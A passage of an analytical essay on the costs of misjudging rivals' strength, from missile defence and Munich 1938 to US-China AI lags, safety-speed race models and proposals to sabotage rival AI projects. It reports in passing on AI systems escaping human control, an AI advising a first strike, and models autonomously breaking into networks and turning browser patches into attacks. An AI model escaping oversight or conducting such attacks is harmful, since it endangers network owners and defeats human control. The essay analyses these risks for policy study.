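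This is a good argument for a missile defence programme, but a weaker one for the 2004 deadline. The first interceptors were in place for 13 years before North Korea tested a missile they were meant to stop, and they later needed an extensive refit, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In 2013 the Defense Secretary announced 14 more interceptors and, as GAO records, set a target of the end of 2017, so an expansion took about four years once the sites and a design existed. The United States could have finished testing first, kept the sites and production line ready, and built most of the interceptors later. But that plan depended on early warning of a North Korean missile, and the agencies had just missed an entire rocket stage.

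The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Golden Dome for America* (2025) makes a similar forecast. It estimates that North Korea has 10 or fewer intercontinental missiles and Iran has none, and projects that in 2035 North Korea will have 50 and Iran 60. The Iranian projection is based on what Iran could do with its space rockets if it chose to. A week after the agency published these figures, President Trump announced the Golden Dome missile defence, initially priced at $175 billion. The Polish research institute PISM noted that no formal National Intelligence Estimate preceded the announcement.

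### What satellites saved

Better information can prevent this kind of waste. In a 1967 remark that Lin quotes, President Lyndon Johnson said that the country had spent $35 billion to $40 billion on space, and that satellite photographs alone made that "worth ten times to us what the whole program has cost". Ten times would be $350 billion to $400 billion, or about five years of the entire American defence budget at the time, so the figure cannot be an estimate of savings from cancelled weapons.

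His figure for the cost is also misleading, because most of the money had gone to civilian projects such as the race to the Moon. The budget for spy satellites was secret, but a rough comparison is possible. The ten missile submarines that McNamara had declined to buy as a hedge would have cost $2.4 billion over five years. If the photographs led officials to drop one order of that size every five years, the savings covered any satellite budget below $480 million a year.

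Satellite photographs ended the missile gap scare, but they showed only the missiles already in place, not how many the Soviet Union meant to build. American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers then stayed too low for years.

### Giving way to an inflated rival

A government that overestimates a rival may give up something it could have kept, even if it buys nothing in response. Suppose the rival demands something worth 100 and will accept a settlement that leaves the government with 20. War would bring losses worth 30, so fighting is worth 100p − 30, where p is the chance of winning. The government should fight if p is above 50 per cent. If the true chance is 60 per cent but cautious analysts report 40, it will settle and end up 10 worse off. A planner who uses maximin will always settle, because he could lose any war.

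The mistake does more harm if the rival might be bluffing. With an even chance that the rival will back down, standing firm is worth 65 on average, or 45 more than settling. Even under the analysts' pessimistic estimate, standing firm is worth 55, so the government should still refuse the demand. An inflated estimate of strength is therefore most likely to cause a retreat when the government also believes that the rival is determined to fight.

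Neville Chamberlain believed this in September 1938, when Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking border region that contained most of Czechoslovakia's fortifications. At Munich, Britain and France agreed to let Germany take it.

British officials feared the German air force above all. According to Air Ministry figures on the military history site Weapons and Warfare, intelligence officers had credited Germany with 800 bombers able to attack Britain from German bases. By September they had identified 738 in units and thought 500 to 600 were serviceable. Britain could mobilise only 96 comparable bombers.

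German records show roughly 580 bombers ready to fly that August, so the British count was nearly right, but the British overestimated what those bombers could do. From bases in Germany, they could have carried only light loads to London, with no fighters to escort them. A German air force study that September concluded that the force lacked the means for a decisive air war against Britain. British planners were working with a forecast of 600,000 dead in the first two months, but bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war. The French air force chief, Joseph Vuillemin, toured German airfields in August and came home predicting that his own force would not last two weeks.

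Nazi propaganda encouraged such fears. In January 1939, Schultz's *Hitler's War Fleet* reported that Hermann Göring's newspaper claimed Germany had had 3,000 front-line aircraft at the time of Munich. That was close to the recorded total, but only about 1,700 were ready to fly.

Most historians think fear of bombing strengthened a policy that Chamberlain had already chosen. He had decided in March, six months before Munich, not to guarantee Czechoslovakia. France did not want to fight, the governments of Canada, Australia and South Africa were reluctant, and Japan and Italy threatened the empire elsewhere. But he did fear bombing. On 24 September he told his cabinet that he had flown home over London and imagined a German bomber on the same course.

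Some writers argue that the retreat was not needless. Crossland, in *Britain's Air Defences and the Munich Crisis*, maintains that Britain was unprepared in the air. Only five of its 29 fighter squadrons had the new Hurricanes. Air Marshal Sir Robert Saundby, quoted in the newspaper report *Britain's 1939 Defences*, put Germany's lead in modern aircraft at three to one in 1938. He said the two countries built about the same number after that. If each had added as many as Britain had at the start, the lead would have fallen to two to one.

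Saundby's calculation leaves out the armies. The Allies lost more than thirty Czechoslovak divisions through the Munich agreement, and over 300 of the German tanks that invaded France in 1940 were Czech-built. In 1939 German air intelligence experts argued that panic over air attack had contributed directly to the surrender at Munich, and that a war in eastern Europe might therefore stay local, but Britain and France declared war two days after Germany invaded Poland. The fear of bombing had also led Britain to spend heavily on fighters and radar, which helped it to survive in 1940. Historians still disagree about whether the Allies would have done better to fight in 1938.

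When German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, French military intelligence counted 295,000 men there, a total that included police and Nazi party formations. About 22,000 soldiers and 14,000 armed police had actually moved in. French generals would act only with a general mobilisation, and ministers facing an election refused to order one. The high estimate gave the generals and ministers a reason for the inaction they probably wanted anyway.

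By 1939 French and British planners expected a long war and thought they would need two years before attacking, according to *Trying Not to Lose It*. French troops advanced a few miles into Germany that September, while most of the German army was in Poland, and then withdrew. In May 1940 the French commander, Maurice Gamelin, blamed his defeat partly on "inferiority of numbers". Chris Intel Corner (2013), a blog on wartime intelligence, checked this claim against German tank records. Germany attacked with about 2,400 tanks, while France alone had more than 3,000 in the north-east. Germany had a clear lead in aircraft, but its advantage on the ground came from concentrating its tanks in the Ardennes, where the French line was weak.

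The overestimate that mattered most in 1940 came in June, after Paris had fallen, when French generals told their government, as Churchill later recalled, that within three weeks England would "have her neck wrung like a chicken". The army in France was already beaten, so a better estimate could not have saved the mainland. But Prime Minister Paul Reynaud had considered fighting on from North Africa with the French fleet, which was still intact, and that made little sense if Britain was about to fall. Historians also point to the millions of refugees on the roads, fear of disorder and many French conservatives' hostility to the Republic, any of which might have led to an armistice even without the mistaken forecast.

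## What underestimating a rival's AI could cost

AI improves within months and outsiders cannot see a model that its developer keeps in-house, whereas the Soviet Union needed years to build its missile force and satellites could photograph the silos. The leading AI developers are American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and their closest rivals are Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Most of the published debate therefore asks whether the United States is underestimating China, though Chinese planners also risk underestimating American AI.

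### The case for assuming the worst

Most new weapons improve one kind of force, but AI might improve intelligence analysis, planning, cyber-attack and weapons design at once. That could give the country leading in AI a decisive advantage, one so large that no rival could resist it. At a congressional hearing in April 2026, described in *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen, 2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, called it essential to keep "a decisive lead in the AI race". Dmitri Alperovitch, a witness, said that whoever fields the best models on the best infrastructure will probably win the century as well as the race. Many people who take this view expect the lead to become decisive with artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

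A government that discovers a rival's AI breakthrough late may also have no time to recover. New missile silos take years to finish, so a government that discovers them late can still respond before they are ready, but a developer that has trained a model can run thousands of copies within days.

AI has already played a part in war. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites accounts that Anthropic's Claude models helped the American military choose targets in Iran in 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Nobody has shown how many they would have struck without AI, so the case is better evidence that AI is useful than that it is decisive.

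### How speed magnifies an error

Researchers often measure AI progress by task length, the time a skilled person would need for a job that a model can finish unaided. If task length doubles every four months, it doubles three times in a year, so a planner who places a rival's AI a year behind its true position underestimates its task length by a factor of eight. If it doubles every seven months, the factor is about 3.3. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, puts the doubling time for cyber tasks at roughly eight months.

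| Error in dating the rival's progress | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times | 2.8 times |

For comparison, the Soviet missile force roughly doubled in the year to October 1967.

Fast growth also calls for a larger safety margin. Suppose analysts can date a rival's progress with a standard deviation of three months, and underestimating that progress costs nine times as much as overestimating it by the same amount. The plan should then assume the rival is 3.8 months ahead of the most likely estimate. If task length doubles every four months, that means planning for 1.9 times the most likely task length. With a standard deviation of six months, it means planning for 3.8 times the most likely length. In the earlier missile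 example, the same cost ratio called for only 1.38 times the most likely estimate.

The military importance of a rise in the length of task an AI model can finish depends on whether it brings a particular dangerous task within reach, so a model that can finish eight-hour jobs is not eight times as dangerous as one that can finish one-hour jobs. For example, AISI runs a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. An eightfold rise in task length from one hour to eight might make little difference to that attack, whereas an eightfold rise from four hours to 32 might make it possible. The measure also comes from computer tasks with clear goals, so it has little bearing on physical military tasks such as sinking a ship.

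### How far behind Chinese models seem to be

Testers usually give many models the same problems and then find the date when an American model first did as well as the best Chinese one does now. Many comparisons use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these are Chinese, while the best American models are closed, meaning they are available only through their developers.

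Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many public tests into one index. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, so that a right answer to a hard question counts for more. CAISI (2026) used this method on DeepSeek V4 Pro with nine tests in five fields, two of them not public. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) did the same for a model from another Chinese company. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested both models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks. The latest figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings with dates, and from Ahmed's (2026) news analysis, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

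| Source and date | What it compared | Chinese or open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models since January, general index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
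| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |
| Ahmed, November 2026 | Chinese models in general | Might reach 9 months |

The figures do not show a clear trend. On AISI's tests, the cyber gap has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months measured through most of 2025. On Epoch's general index, the lag has widened slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Timing explains some of the difference, because the lag is shortest when a new Chinese model comes out and then grows by a month every month until the next one.

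Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which sounds much smaller. Rosen cites a Stanford University finding that the top American model led by 2.7 per cent, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) claimed a record low of about 3 per cent. Such figures mean little unless the reader knows which test was used, because good models all score near the top on easy tests. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 99, but on a set of abstract puzzles the scores were 46 and 79 per cent. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, argues more broadly that any single number hides which abilities the models have.

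Remler argues that a government should ask what Chinese models can do, however far behind they are. Ranking them against American models encourages complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. His chart of hacking scores, with data up to April 2026, could encourage either reaction, because the gap was widening while the Chinese scores kept rising. He judged that Chinese models still needed human guidance for complex attacks but might not need it later in 2026.

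The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed a 20-hour network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven. Kimi K3 was also far behind at writing attacks on the Chrome browser. It never gained full control in 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. Although the American models would rank comfortably ahead, the owner of a small, badly defended network now faces a Chinese model that can break in by itself once it has a first foothold, and that was due for free release.

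### Why public models can mislead

Public scores can make Chinese models look too strong, because developers choose which results to publish. Judging by DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about two months behind, but CAISI found a gap of eight months using tests it had fixed in advance. Z.ai ranked GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. When CAISI ran a private programming test that no developer could have trained on, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 per cent.

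The scores may also overstate what Chinese companies could achieve alone, because these companies can train their models on the answers of better American ones, a practice called distillation, and learn from American papers, products and mistakes. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from the United States in these ways. The shorter gap is more relevant to planners worried that China will match each American advance, and the longer one to planners worried that it will pull ahead.

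Public scores can also make China look weaker than it is. Carlos Perez, a security specialist quoted by The Cipher Brief, says China runs models it has not released, so the true gap "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest". AISI did not tune the open-weight models for its tests and thinks it slightly underestimated them. One long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker with a weaker model can afford many more tries. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten, ten attempts give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. The simulation had no defenders, though, and in a real network the failed attempts might alert them.

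American laboratories also have unreleased models. CAISI compared only publicly released ones, so any American model still in the laboratory would make the true gap wider than the published one. If American companies held new models back for six more months of safety tests, the published gap could almost vanish even though China had not gained any ground.

Computing power is easier to estimate than unreleased software. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. This is reassuring evidence for Washington, but a count of chips, like a count of weapons, doesn't measure how skillfully they are used.

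Governments could at least test publicly available models sooner. When Remler wrote in June 2026, the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, and he complained of delays of weeks or months. He wants each assessment published within 72 hours of a model's release. With a doubling time of four months, an estimate falls about 19 per cent further behind with each month of delay.

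### What the DeepSeek surprise showed

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a little-known company owned by a Chinese hedge fund, released a model called R1 that rivalled the best American ones. DeepSeek claimed a training cost of about $6 million, but that covered only the final training run of the model R1 was built on, not earlier research. The investor Marc Andreessen called the release AI's "Sputnik moment". According to 80,000 Hours, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and commentators declared that China had caught up.

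Observers had underestimated China in one respect. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, says that people had once put the gap at 12 to 14 months, and that neither the American nor the Chinese government knew much about what DeepSeek was doing. The first claim fits the market's shock. The second is hard to check, because intelligence agencies do not publish what they know. DeepSeek had published the model underneath R1 a month earlier, and few people outside the field had paid attention, so secrecy was not the main cause of the underestimate.

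The reaction then went too far. Epoch AI gives DeepSeek's improved R1 of May 2025 a score of 142, level with a Claude model from February and about five points below OpenAI's o3 from April. Nearly two years after the shock, Chinese models are still around six months behind. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is too strong, since Klaassen and McDonald (2026) report in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* that 260 Chinese hospitals have adopted DeepSeek. Cloutier and colleagues do accept that newer Chinese models can do many of the coding jobs that earn Anthropic its money.

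Observers underestimated how fast a follower with few chips could move, then mistook it for a leader. The first error did no known harm to American security and lasted only until people tried the model. Observers could not try a secret military system, so a wrong estimate of one could last longer. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, thinks many people in Washington are still shaken by the episode and suspect that China has a hidden advantage no test has caught.

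### Whether a lead would be decisive

The strongest doubts about worst-case planning for AI concern how much a country would gain from leading in it. Graylin argues that AI improves continuously and that no single threshold makes its owner all-powerful. Rivals would soon copy any breakthrough. The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and software is harder to guard than uranium.

He points to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking skill alarmed governments in April 2026, and says new tests soon showed that GPT-5.5 was as good. CAISI's figures support him only in part. GPT-5.5 scored higher on a set of hacking puzzles (70 per cent against 66) but lower on building complete attacks (41 per cent against 57). Both models are American, so they show how quickly domestic competitors catch up with each other. The Chinese lag of several months is the better guide to how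 quickly a foreign rival would follow.

Armed forces are also slow to adopt what laboratories invent. Graylin says approving a model for secret American military networks can take more than 12 months, and cites reports that officers planned the Iran operations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then 20 months old. Weapons have little room or power for large models, and jamming can cut their link to a data centre. Commanders also have to learn when to trust the output. Remler calls these engineering and bureaucratic problems, which a determined army could solve.

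If the reports about Iran are right, they weaken both sides of the argument. An army that needs more than a year to adopt a model gains little from being six months ahead. But DeepSeek V4 Pro performs about as well as GPT-5, which is more than a year newer than the model in those reports. China may therefore already have models good enough for similar planning, and a larger American lead in the laboratory would not change that. Aaron Estes, a former defence official quoted by The Cipher Brief, expects the advantage to go to whoever has better data, better links to command systems and more willingness to use AI.

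Some writers conclude that China is ahead in the areas that matter most. Klaassen and McDonald cite its robots, automated ports and hospitals, and draw on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that spreading a technology through an economy usually matters more than small gains in performance. Their evidence is mostly civilian, and much of it concerns ordinary automation, so it is weak evidence about an army. Qian warns that people often mistake such resources for useful AI capabilities.

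Cyber-attacks are the clearest exception to slow adoption, because an attacker needs no new weapons and few trained troops. Epoch reported in October 2026 that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 could study security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users, and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. For such attacks, a small error in estimating how far Chinese models lag behind American ones can matter. Suppose hospitals need seven months to secure their systems and begin when an American model first shows a new hacking skill. They finish in time if Chinese models are seven months behind, but are exposed for three months if the true lag is four. If the hospitals had assumed a four-month lag and paid for a faster programme, and the lag had turned out to be seven months, they would have spent extra money, but the better security would still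 have protected them from ordinary criminals.

### If AI speeds up its own research

People who expect AI to take over much of the work of improving AI, a process they call recursive self-improvement, have an answer to each of these doubts. Unlike a nuclear bomb, a good enough AI researcher would help to design a better version of itself. A country could then win the race without a finish line, by reaching a point beyond which its progress speeds up. Copying would become harder because a leader that kept its best models for its own research would leave rivals with nothing to distil. And an AI that could write and test software at great speed might shorten the years that armies need to adopt it, or do damage through computer networks without armies.

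A small lead could matter much more once AI speeds up research. In a simple model, the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months and the rival is six months behind, so the leader's AI can complete tasks 2.8 times as long as the rival's. The leader's AI then becomes good enough to double the speed of research. By the time the rival reaches that level six months later, the leader has made a year's worth of normal progress, and its AI can complete tasks eight times as long as the rival's. If research tripled in speed, they would be about 23 times as long. In both cases the rival would still be exactly six months behind, so published lags like those in the table above would not reveal the change.

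Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warns in the essay Qian quotes that if democracies slow AI down for safety by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". On this view, underestimating China could mean giving up the lead just before it became most valuable.

The weak point of this argument is that nobody knows how large the speed-up would be. AI researchers need computing power for their experiments, and a thousand of them sharing the same chips would soon be waiting for results. ChinaTalk notes that each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, which would also slow runaway progress. If the speed-up were only 10 per cent, the leader's figure in the example would rise from 2.8 to 3.1 times the rival's.

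China's shortage of chips also makes it unlikely that a Chinese company would reach the critical point first. A planner in Washington should still give that outcome some weight, because the loss might be enormous, but much less than if the two countries had equal computing power. A planner in Beijing has more reason to fear that an American company would get there first.

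## What overestimating a rival's AI could cost

Unlike a surplus missile, which usually sits unused in its silo, a surplus AI system can do harm if its developers skipped tests to finish it sooner, because nobody then knows how it will behave. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the example of a system that analyses intelligence, wrongly concludes that an attack is imminent and advises striking first. Some researchers fear worse accidents, such as a system more capable than people escaping human control. Such accidents could harm the country that built the system, its rival and neutral countries.

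Governments and companies face a safety-performance trade-off, the choice between making a technology safer and getting it sooner. A government that thinks its rival is about to overtake it has a reason to choose speed. If it is wrong about the rival, it has taken a safety risk unnecessarily, as well as wasting money.

### The price of a surplus unit

In the running example, each missing unit cost 9 and each surplus unit cost 1, which gave a plan of 138. Suppose each surplus unit also adds 0.8 percentage points to the chance of a serious accident that would cost 1,000. This adds an expected 8 to the cost of a surplus unit, raising it from 1 to 9. The critical percentile falls from 90 per cent to 9/(9 + 9), or 50 per cent, so the right plan is the most likely estimate of 100, with no safety margin.

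| Cost of a unit of excess, including accidents | Critical percentile | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90th | 138 |
| 2 | 82nd | 127 |
| 4.5 | 67th | 113 |
| 9 | 50th | 100 |
| 18 | 33rd | 87 |

This calculation understates the risk of rushing because it counts accident losses only for units that prove unnecessary. A system rushed into service can fail even if the rival is strong. If every unit carries a loss of 9 from spending and accident risk, and a missing unit still causes a loss of 10, a unit is worth building only when the chance of needing it is above 90 per cent. The plan then falls to about 62 units.

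Nobody knows the accident cost, so a government can't tell which row of the table applies to it. Extra chips, power stations and defences against hackers add little accident risk, so a planner can still keep a generous margin of those without shortening safety tests.

### Capability minus safety

How much safety a state gives up depends on what it expects its rival to do. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled two states competing to build a dangerous military technology, such as a powerful AI system. The race has four steps:

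1. Each state starts with a capability, x, which can lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each state chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance is k = x − s.
3. The first state wins with probability e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)), a logistic function. The number m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning.
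4. The winner uses the technology. It works with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to the loser, where η, or enmity, is how much a state minds losing to this particular rival. A disaster is worth 0 to both.

If one of two equally capable states cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50 per cent to only 52 per cent when m is 1, but to 73 per cent when m is 10 and 99 per cent when m is 50. States therefore have little reason to cut corners when m is low and success depends mostly on luck.

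In the simplest case neither state knows either side's capability, including its own. Both then choose the same safety:

s* = min{1, μ / (2η[F(μ) − F(0)])}

Here F(c) is the probability that a state's capability, adjusted for luck on both sides, is at most c. A state that gives up a little safety is more likely to win, but its victory is more likely to end in disaster, and the formula marks the point where the two effects balance. The term in square brackets rises towards 1 as luck matters less, which lowers safety. Greater enmity lowers it too. With μ at 1.44 and η at 0.9, the values in the article's main illustration, the formula gives these results:

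| Decisiveness, m | Safety each state chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.99 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 11% |
| 20 | 0.84 | 16% |
| No limit | 0.80 | 20% |

Enmity can matter as much as decisiveness. With m at 10, both states would keep full safety if η were below about 0.8.

### When each side can see the other

In real races, states know something about their own capability. If each knows its own capability but not its rival's, weak states cut safety because they expect to be behind, while strong states can maintain more of it. Emery-Xu and colleagues proved that such a race is never safer than one in which no state knows its own capability or its rival's.

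If both capabilities are public, the danger depends on the gap between them. Solving the model with m = 10 and η = 0.9 gives the figures below.

| Gap in capability | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 53% |
| 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 9% |

Public knowledge of rivals' capabilities makes a lopsided race safer and a close one much more dangerous. Averaging over all possible gaps, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high, above about 6 in their illustration. At lower values, evenly matched states that know they are level gain little from cutting corners and soon stop, while weak states that don't know their rival's capabilities keep taking risks.

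Nobody in this model is mistaken, so it does not directly cover an overestimate, but the table suggests what one would do. Suppose the true gap is 1.0, and the leader wrongly believes that the laggard has drawn level. The leader cuts its safety from 0.99 to 0.22, which raises its chance of winning from about 90 per cent to almost 100 and the chance of disaster from 9 per cent to about 78. These numbers come from an invented race, but the mistake would be harmful for any large m, because the leader gives up most of its safety for a victory that was already likely.

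The basic model also counts only the winner's accidents. Real developers test their systems during the race, so a loser can cause a disaster before it loses. An extension of the model includes the loser's safety. If it mattered as much as the winner's, the chance of disaster in the case without information would rise from 11 to 51 per cent at m = 10. Each state would bear the full loss of speed from its own caution but get only part of the benefit.

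### Whether a close rival is the more dangerous one

A state in that race gets only one decision. Stafford and his co-authors let the race run over several periods, so a state can also wait. In each period it can deploy the most powerful AI it knows how to build, a weaker one it understands better, or nothing, and it may learn more before the next period. Winning has a payoff of 0, losing has a payoff between −1 and 0, and a disaster gives both sides a payoff of −1.

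*Safety Not Guaranteed* argues that a close race can be safer or more dangerous than an unequal one. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back until it catches up, so the danger grows as the gap closes. If they are very hostile and the laggard is not far behind, it gambles on a risky version of the technology until it catches up, and then the danger falls. Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners. Those far behind give up, and those running level will not cheat if they are likely to get caught, but a runner slightly too far back knows they can win only by taking a short cut.

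The model assumes that states see each other's progress correctly, so applying it to overestimates is again an inference. A leader that mistakes a far-behind and only moderately hostile rival for an equal will probably deploy sooner than it needs to. If the rival is instead desperate, the same mistake leads the leader to wait too long, because it expects patience from a rival that is about to gamble.

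Safety research does not always solve the problem either. In one example with low enmity, states always deployed the most powerful version when each use carried less than about a 17 per cent risk of disaster, but held back when the risk was above 20 per cent. Making the technology slightly safer could therefore lead to more use and more total risk. Safety work was certain to help only once the technology was safe enough that states would have deployed it anyway.

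### Pausing out of self-interest

These models let states trade safety for speed but not stop racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race or pause on the way to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically relevant thinking. Pausing carries no risk of causing a catastrophe, while a state that races gains speed but has a 15 per cent chance of causing one if it wins. A safe win is worth 1, and both states lose C in a catastrophe, where C can be larger than 1. In Emery-Xu's model, by contrast, a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy.

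The formulas give two thresholds for C when two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about the technology. If C is below about 1.6, both race. If it is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to pause only if the other does, so pausing depends on whether they trust each other. If it is above about 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced.

Overestimating the rival can move a state across these thresholds. In this model, racing gives a state an advantage of 0.15. A state with a lead of 0.3, twice that, should pause whatever the rival does and however small C is, because the lead makes it very likely to win safely. If it wrongly thinks the rival is level, it will keep racing against a racing rival unless it believes a catastrophe would be nearly nine times as bad as a safe victory is good.

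Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38 to 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a one-in-ten chance of a disaster on this scale. They also argue that governments increasingly fear such a disaster, which would make a moratorium more likely. Their evidence includes President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025.

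### The German bomb

Governments have rushed a dangerous technology before because they overestimated a rival. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and most of the scientists who pressed for the American Manhattan Project did so mainly because they feared a Nazi bomb. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. His advisers thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war.

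That same summer the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Calculations made this look very improbable, but some physicists still worried about it when they tested the first bomb in July 1945. By then the original reason for haste had gone. American investigators had found papers in Strasbourg in November 1944 showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and Germany had surrendered in May. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project in late 1944, but nearly everyone else carried on, now with Japan as the target.

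In 1947 Newsweek quoted Einstein as saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail to build one. The Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of American output in 1944. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying on the project also helped another rival, the Soviet Union, build its bomb a year or two sooner.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists accepts that the scientists were right to press for the bomb in 1942, given what they knew. A worst-case plan was reasonable when a Nazi monopoly was possible and American intelligence on Germany was poor. The mistake was to leave the programme unchanged when the evidence later changed. The case is good evidence that a high estimate can cause haste, but weaker evidence that haste leads to disaster, because no accident on the scale Teller feared happened.

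### Sabotage and strikes

A government that thinks its rival is about to build a decisive AI system could try to stop the project instead of trying to build one first. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a way to live with this danger called "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under it, any state that tried to dominate the others through AI should expect the others to sabotage its project, first with hidden cyber-attacks on the training of its models and, as a last resort, with missile strikes on its data centres. The three thought states were already in this situation and wanted them to make it more stable by settling the steps of escalation in advance and building data centres far from cities.

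The proposal depends on good estimates, and errors matter most for the mildest attacks. Suppose a rival's success would do a state 50 units of harm. If a cyber-attack would bring retaliation that does 5 units of harm, it is worthwhile whenever the rival's chance of success is above 10 per cent. If bombing would bring 30 units of harm, it is worthwhile only above 60 per cent. If analysts reported a 20 per cent chance when the true figure was 5, the state would not bomb, but it would launch a cyber-attack that leaves both sides worse off, and the victim might respond with a heavier attack. A data centre training a dangerous model can look much the same from outside as one serving ordinary customers, so attackers would have to rely heavily on spies.

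Players in war games often behave as the proposal predicts. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of a game in which teams play governments and AI companies. The players usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. The evidence is the recollections of the organisers, who designed the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and players face no real consequences for starting a war. But the organisers say the games made them more worried about a military conflict over AI.

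Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in AI Prospects' *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that no state can now be justifiably confident of winning. Experts disagree about what the next systems will do, systems that excel in tests often fail against an adversary, and hackers may have stolen more than their victims know. Drexler thinks certainty would be more dangerous than this doubt. If one side concluded, rightly or wrongly, that it was going to lose, it might see defeat as a threat to its existence and consider using nuclear weapons. It could, for example, explode one high above the sea, which would wreck electronics for hundreds of kilometres inland without directly killing anyone, and hope that the other side would retaliate with nothing worse.

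If he is right, a country's overestimate of a rival's AI is most dangerous when the country believes it has already lost. Chinese planners could reach that conclusion more easily than American ones because China is short of chips.

Drexler proposes three remedies. States would verify limits on each other's weapons without seeing how the weapons work, which he calls structured transparency. They would look for arrangements that benefit each of them, since advanced AI could make everyone much richer. They would also move from offensive weapons to defensive ones, which don't threaten others. States could begin without giving up their current positions, because small joint projects on testing methods or safety standards would help each side even if nothing followed.

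Drexler's first remedy is to have inspectors confirm what a rival's weapons cannot do. This is consistent with Emery-Xu's finding that public knowledge makes a close and decisive race more dangerous, because that finding concerns knowledge of how capable the rival is. A state that learns only that its rival has caught up has a reason to hurry, but proof that the rival's systems are not built to attack gives it a reason to slow down. However, nobody has shown that inspectors could check such limits in software that its owner can copy and change.

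### An AI "missile gap"

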